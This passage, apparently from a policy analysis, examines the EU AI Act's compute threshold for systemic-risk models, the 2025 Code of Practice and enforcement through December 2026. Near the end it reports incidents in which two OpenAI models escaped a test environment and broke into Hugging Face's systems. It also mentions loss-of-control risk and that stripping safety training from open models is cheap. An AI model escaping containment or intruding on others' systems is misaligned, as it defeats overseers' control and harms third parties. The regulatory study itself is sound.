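| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Meta trained its two Llama models on nearly the same amount of text, so the difference in their training compute comes almost entirely from their size. The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

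OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on the day the final trilogue began, are about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in the Spanish note of 28 November.

A company can also estimate its training compute from its hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, about 4,400 chips would take twelve weeks to perform 10^25 operations. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

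Deciding which operations to include is harder. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts everything a developer does before deployment to improve the model's capabilities, including generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. They noted that fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also noted that developers fine-tune too often for anyone to keep measuring it.

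Leaving reinforcement learning out of the compute count was reasonable in 2024. Since then, developers have spent far more on this stage of training, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A count that excluded it would now miss a substantial part of what makes a model capable, so the EU's broader definition has held up better.

The Commission published guidelines on these questions on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They include an annex on estimating compute from either the hardware or the model's design (full text in PPC Land, 2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Orrick expects them to change as the technology does (*EU Commission*, 2025).

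They also set a rough threshold for the lower tier. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in its working document that spring.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The working document, summarised in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025), would have made a company the provider of a systemic-risk model if its changes took more than a third of 10^25 operations. The AI Office knew of no modification that large. The final guidelines instead compare the modification's compute with that of the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

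A publisher that fine-tunes the largest Llama model on ten million tokens of recipes, to make a chatbot that answers questions about its cookbooks, uses about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. It would need roughly 500,000 times as many to take on Meta's duties, which is sensible for a publisher. But removing a model's safety training also takes very little compute, so someone who did that to an open model would stay just as far below the threshold.

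### The case for compute in 2024

Heim and Koessler, who were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest argument for thresholds like the EU's. They start from the scaling laws, an empirical finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly regularly as developers increase training compute. Fewer errors usually mean more capabilities. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong objective, and more people are likely to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

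Other measures track risk more closely than compute does. A regulator would learn more from testing whether a model can help design a pathogen than from knowing how many operations were used to train it. But such tests are difficult and expensive, and nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users is also unknown until the model is on the market. Developers can easily calculate compute at the planning stage, and the company that owns the data centre can confirm it without learning how the model works.

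Compute also rises with spending, so a start-up that cannot afford a very large training run does not need lawyers to find out whether it is in the tier. A developer cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because it would usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly the result the regulator wanted.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and a cruder one for risk. They therefore recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models a regulator should examine, then basing the required safety measures on the results. They thought the AI Act mostly followed this approach. Developers of models in the Act's upper tier must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but the threshold itself does not determine which safeguards they must use.

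Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, was sceptical of the threshold. He questioned how the Commission would audit a company's figures and what they would show about a model's importance or risk. He also thought that counting operations departed from the European habit of writing technology-neutral laws, and that the count would mean little for a model trained on a quantum computer. The Commission could check a company's figures against cloud providers' sales records, but the biggest developers increasingly own their data centres, so the only records would be their own.

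### Was the line too high?

Two days after the December deal, Hacker (2023) argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was too high. He knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it. GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which millions of people were using, would have only the "toothless" minimum duties. He asked the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act.

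He also cited The Future Society's estimate that compliance would cost the developer of a 10^24 FLOP model about 1% of its total development costs, which he thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford. He wanted much stricter rules for open models. Developers would be prohibited from publishing the weights of models at around 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, because users can remove the safeguards and seek help with malware or biological weapons.

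In May, Hacker told the Bundestag that general risk assessment at the level of the model was excessive. But in December he wanted compulsory red-teaming for every foundation model. His reason was the value-chain argument that it is cheaper to correct an error once in the model than in every product built on it.

But his objection was really to the definition of high-impact capabilities, which GPT-3.5 did not meet because it did not match GPT-4. If the Commission had lowered the presumption to 10^24, OpenAI could still have argued that GPT-3.5 lacked those capabilities. A tier covering every model that can do serious harm would need a definition that does not depend on what the best model can do.

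### Better models from less compute

In 2026 the opposite complaint is more common, that the figure is becoming a worse measure of how capable a model is. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, list ways to get similar results with fewer operations, including mixture-of-experts designs and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens.

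DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the effect can be. By the formula, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, yet it did better on most tests. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it in January 2025 was close to the best in the world in mathematics and programming. There was a good case for including that model in the tier based on its capabilities, but its compute was well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

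Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, causes a similar problem. Suppose Meta's 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of training text for a 70-billion-parameter one. This takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. Under Recital 111, these operations count towards the smaller model's total, which rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.1 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The far larger amount of compute used to train the larger model does not seem to count, although the smaller one benefits from it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses this by covering models distilled from a covered model.

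Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They also noted that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A developer could start with a model trained on 2 × 10^24 operations, apply such methods cheaply, and match the performance of a model trained on 1 to 4 × 10^25.

This is a serious weakness if the threshold is meant to find every dangerous model. It matters less if the threshold is meant to find the leading ones, because the leading companies use the same efficient methods and also use more compute. The presumption reliably covers their models but tends to miss those of the companies just behind them, which the Commission can designate only if it notices them.

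Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and sell models that are more prone to error as a result. A mid-sized company at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might be tempted to do this, but OpenAI and Google seem unlikely to give up the lead to save about 1% of their costs. The number of models above the threshold suggests that few companies have deliberately stayed below it.

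### Compute that the law does not count

Caputo was writing in early 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their answers improve when they have more time. Leading companies were also reportedly disappointed with their largest pre-training runs. One explanation was a shortage of text. By one estimate, the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

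Caputo argued that if progress came mainly from thinking time, the threshold would miss its source. Recital 111 counts only compute used before deployment, so a model's total would be the same whether it spent a minute or a week on a user's question, even though the results could be very different. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier if they no longer needed an enormous training run, which would make it harder for the AI Office to know which ones to watch. He noted that the tier covers "models", while the danger may increasingly come from agents and systems built around them.

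The first of these worries was only partly justified. Training a model to reason well takes a lot of compute, which counts toward the threshold because it is used before deployment. Companies also kept building larger models. But the presumption does not account for how long a customer lets a model reason or which tools the model has. Annex XIII does mention tools and autonomy, so the Commission could take a powerful agent into account when deciding whether to designate the model behind it.

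### ESM3 and the specialised models

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, is the clearest example of possibly dangerous models outside the tier. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's developers should have the duties of the upper tier, but conclude that they do not under the current rules.

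They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. This is their assessment, not an experimental result. They acknowledge that other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger, partly because someone still has to do the laboratory work. They reply that help with only some of the steps can still raise an attacker's overall chance of success.

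The protein model ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the presumption's threshold, but compute is not the only obstacle to classifying it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but only general-purpose models are eligible. The Act requires "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks" without specifying whether many different tasks within biology are enough. The guidelines use language generation as a criterion, apparently meaning human language, and give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is excluded.

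Qureshi and colleagues seem to overstate the training compute of the smallest version of ESM3, which affects their argument. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, which anyone can download. It has 1.4 billion parameters, so with 771 billion tokens the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of their figure. Their figure is much closer to what would be expected for the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's servers, with safety filters. The freely available model, which worries them most, is probably below even the guidelines' benchmark of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

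This makes the gap in the law wider than they thought. Lowering the general threshold far enough to include the small, downloadable version of ESM3 would also bring in very many harmless language models. A separate threshold for biological models is more practical, and the United States has used two: 10^23 in Biden's executive order, and 10^24 in the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025. Even these would have missed the small ESM3. For small specialised models, a regulator probably has to look at what the model does.

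The omission of narrow models goes back to the Parliament's definition of June 2023, six months before biological weapons entered the text.

### From a handful of models to dozens

The tier was always likely to grow after the negotiators chose 10^25. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as close to the frontier as GPT-4 was in early 2023 would take more than 10^27 operations to train three years later, over a hundred times the threshold. Chips also become cheaper, so companies well behind the leaders can afford training runs that only the leaders could afford before.

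In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for MLex that tens of models would probably cross that threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The most recent count of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a compliance news brief, reports more than 30, citing the research group Epoch AI. A few weeks earlier, Tech Jack Solutions had reported 12 "notable" models, also citing Epoch AI. Developers did not train 18 such models in between, so the two figures must count different things. Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, which suggests that the 2026 total is well above 30.

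Even 30 models are enough to strain the Act's design. The definition depends on whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and most models trained with 2 or 3 × 10^25 operations no longer do. Their developers could now reasonably argue that the presumption is wrong in their case. Article 52 treats such arguments as exceptional, but they may become routine if the threshold stays where it is, and the AI Office would have to examine each one.

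### Still 10^25 in December 2026

The Commission has known about the problem for some time. In a spring 2025 working document, its AI Office called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and was looking for alternatives that would be relatively easy to measure. The Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, was working on related questions, including how to identify general-purpose models. So far, this work has not led to a replacement for the compute test in the law.

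In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief national governments that September on its plans for updating the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal list in February 2026 included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while the criteria for systemic risk were among the items that could wait. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one.

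That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant to simplify the rules, amended the AI Act for the first time. It did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which remains in the consolidated text of 27 July, and no delegated act had changed it by early December. Parliament and Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so a change could not take effect immediately.

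There are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, for example if regulators learn that models just above the line are fairly harmless, or if so many small companies cross it that supervision becomes a burden on everyone. Both conditions now apply to some extent. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the Commission's explanation that models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood", which was true of GPT-4 in 2023 but is much less true of a similar model today.

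California and New York have both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, while New York's also requires that the compute for the model cost more than $100 million. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would match theirs and better fit the Act's own definition, which is tied to the most advanced models. But more models like DeepSeek's would then fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

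It is now better equipped to do so. The scientific panel that can send qualified alerts did not exist until June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed its initial work on evaluations and on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account does not mention the threshold.

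The Commission still depends largely on developers to report how much compute they used to train their models. That autumn, The Future Society and two other organisations, supported by Stuart Russell and two MEPs, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

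## The systemic-risk duties in practice, 2024 to December 2026

Article 55 of the final law requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. These duties take up less than a page and do not specify how much testing is enough, which dangers to test for, or what to do if a test goes badly.

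The negotiators of 2023 left these questions to a code of practice. Signing the Code is optional, but the duties are not.

### Who wrote the Code

In September 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They ran four working groups with almost a thousand participants, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). One group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to all general-purpose models. The other three wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the upper tier. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

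Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the pause letter, was now helping to write the Code. Rishi Bommasani, who had led Stanford's comparison of developers with the Parliament's draft, was a vice-chair of the transparency group. Experts were therefore much more directly involved in the Code than in any draft of the Act, as were the companies, which took part in the working groups and had their own workshops with the chairs.

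The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply. The safety chapter turns Article 55 into procedures:

| Duty in Article 55 | What a company that signs the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Test it before release, and have independent outside evaluators test it too, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found |
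| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Identify the risks, estimate them, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards, and keep watching after release |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model and its computers | Decide which attackers to defend against, including criminals and the company's own staff, and build defences to match |

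The rule on outside evaluators restores a provision that negotiators dropped in December 2023. Its exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator reflects the shortage of expertise that the Parliament noted in June 2023.

A company that signs must also write a general safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model it releases. The framework must state who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that companies must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these responsibilities matters because a company about to release a profitable model needs somebody with the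 authority to object.

### How much risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, companies must decide how much risk they will accept. For each systemic risk, a company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached.

For biological weapons, a company might put a model in the lowest tier if it is no more useful to an attacker than a search engine, in a middle tier if it noticeably helps a novice, and in the top tier if it could help a trained biologist make something new. The company describes the safeguards each tier would need. It then tests the model, allows a safety margin because the tests may have missed something, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold the model back or, if customers already have it, restrict or withdraw it until the safeguards are good enough.

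This is stricter than Article 28b, which did not clearly require companies to withhold a model. However, each company defines its own tiers. Two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both follow the Code, if each can justify its criteria to the AI Office. The Code contains no common standard like the pause letter's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

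Some companies have also written "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them consider releasing an unsafe model if a competitor has done so, on the reasoning that their own model would then add little to the danger. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told the Code's signatories that they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

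These clauses put the "race" described in the pause letter into contract terms. If companies could use them freely, the least careful developer would set the standard for all the others. The AI Office's answer makes that harder but does not rule it out, and nobody has yet had to decide what counts as exceptional.

### Which risks a company must look for

Under the final Code, every company in the upper tier that signs must assess four risks:

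- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as the strategic deception of large populations or important decision-makers

Loss of control, as the Code defines it, is very close to what researchers call a failure of corrigibility. The negotiators had dropped the word "corrigibility" along with Article 28b, but the idea returned in the Code.

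In the first draft, of November 2024, the list also included large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a second list, along with other risks to fundamental rights, public health and democratic processes. Companies only had to consider whether to add anything from this second list to their assessments.

Later that month a group of MEPs who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology. According to ANSA, they complained that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", and said this had never been the intention of the trilogue agreement. They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law through a code of practice, which they called dangerous and undemocratic. They asked Virkkunen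 to reject the Code if it failed to protect society from such risks.

The MEPs had a good argument based on the Act's text. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and the accompanying recital lists bias and disinformation. A code is supposed to describe how companies can meet a duty, so it should not remove much of what the duty covers.

But the Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the MEPs' examples fit that requirement poorly. They imagined a leading developer that adopted extreme political positions, made election interference easier, contributed to discrimination or spread illegal content. All of this could do great damage, but most of it would also be possible with a model several years old, and the first example depends more on the company's owners than on the model's capabilities. The drafters had inherited this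 conflict from the negotiators, including Benifei.

The final Code partly meets the MEPs' demands. The four compulsory risks stayed the same, and discrimination is still not among them. But a company must now also list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must then examine those risks and decide which are systemic.

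Suppose a developer finds that its newest model ranks women's CVs lower than men's. The developer must consider whether this is a systemic risk, but may conclude that it is not, because older models did the same. The safety chapter then imposes no further duty to address the bias. The developer cannot exclude the risk of biological weapons in this way, because the Code requires an assessment of that risk for every model in the tier.

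This continued the 2023 dispute between *Stochastic Parrots* and FLI. The Code's drafters addressed present harms but let each company decide whether they count. They may also have chosen the four risks for a practical reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had voluntary safety policies covering weapons and cyberattacks, so they could sign without changing much, but none had a comparable procedure for discrimination.

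Another law now covers some of what the MEPs wanted. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's effects on fundamental rights, elections and minors. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface regards that law as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She adds that it does not regulate how companies build or train models, and recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Dividing the work between two laws is sensible for ChatGPT, but it does not address a biased model that reaches the public only through other companies' products, such as a CV sorter.

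### Who signed

By early August 2025, the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral was one of the first to announce that it would sign, less than two years after lobbying against binding rules for models. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that parts of the Act and the Code could slow down European AI, depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets.

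Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. His second claim has some support, since the Act does not mention the Code's outside evaluators or risk tiers. Even without signing, Meta would have to evaluate its largest models and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories either.

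Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported. Musk had also signed the pause letter in 2023. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. It has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to deal with the regulator, but it does not prove that the company follows the Code. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office had little choice, because it had no power to enforce the duties for the first year.

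### The amending law of 2026

While companies were preparing for enforcement, the EU was negotiating amendments to the Act. The Commission had proposed them in a package called the "digital omnibus" after complaints that the rules were too burdensome. Negotiations broke down in the spring of 2026 over whether makers of machinery and medical devices should follow their own sector's laws instead of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a compromise in May, and the Parliament adopted it without further changes on 16 June, as the Council of the European Union recorded the next day. It entered into force on 27 July (Cooley (2026)).

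The law mainly delays the duties for high-risk AI systems. Those for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The reason given in the Council's text is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

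The amendments changed very little for developers of general-purpose models. They do not suspend or postpone these developers' duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes. One change that affects these developers indirectly is the AI Office's larger role in enforcement, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Commission had wanted the office to supervise AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

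The other change lets model developers check more thoroughly for bias, although the duty to examine their data for bias disappeared with Article 28b. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly protects. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The amended version extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, under the same safeguards.

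The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated a firm that sells a CV sorter but not the maker of the underlying model. At the end of 2026, the AI Office can already fine the model's maker, while the delay has given the firm selling the CV sorter another year before its main duties begin.

### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, the Commission gained the power to enforce them through the AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a failure or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's access to the EU market, a power that Stan (2026) describes in *The EU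 can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The leading companies replace their models so often that the later deadline matters mostly for older ones.

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and in September the New York Times reported about 40 in its AI safety unit. With more than 30 models above the compute threshold, that is at most about one person per model. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for downstream providers that do not get the information they need, so the firm with the CV sorter can now complain about OpenAI.

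Benifei was dissatisfied before the AI Office had used any of its powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and called on the office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

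On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies, but said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
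- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many had supplied little detail. Three years after the Parliament's vote, companies and regulators were still arguing about how much detail was enough.

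The office called its letters simple requests. If a company does not answer one, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding, even if its model breaks no rule.

Axel Voss, who had followed the Act since before ChatGPT, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. In an open letter to EU leaders that autumn, which Stuart Russell supported, a group of organisations asked the Commission to follow up its questions with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (Uuk). The AI Office had held those powers for less than four months, however, and if a court later annulled a fine for lack of evidence, that would weaken the law more than a slow start would.

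### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, as the Parliament's 2023 text did. Two disputes in 2026 showed how important that exemption is.

In the spring, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model because it feared that people could use it to exploit software vulnerabilities. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the head of the AI Office and Virkkunen to a hearing. According to the draft agenda, the hearing was to cover the safety and cybersecurity risks of advanced AI and their relation to EU regulation. Anthropic also briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company was in regular contact with the AI Office because it had signed the Code.

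Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain compared the EU's response with Britain's. The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Mythos within six days and found it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The institute had no legal right to test the model and relied on Anthropic's goodwill. The EU had a law covering this kind of risk, but less technical expertise. Farrell argued that the duties apply throughout a model's life, including its initial training, which would give the AI Office a basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU. He wanted the EU to combine its legal powers with British-style testing.

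His condition about plans for the EU market matters because it is much harder to argue that the Act applies if a company keeps a dangerous model for its own use, even though an internal model can also escape or be stolen.

The other dispute began in October, when the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and some lawyers thought the exemption put these cases outside the office's authority.

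Article 55 makes it difficult to read the exemption as covering everything that happens before a model's release. It requires companies to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, a word the negotiators added in the last days before the December 2023 deal. The word would have almost no effect if the exemption were that broad. A court could reconcile the two provisions by exempting basic research and models that a company never offers in the EU, while holding the company responsible for how it tests a model it is about to sell there. The exemption is weakest when a company retests a model that is already on the market.

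In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
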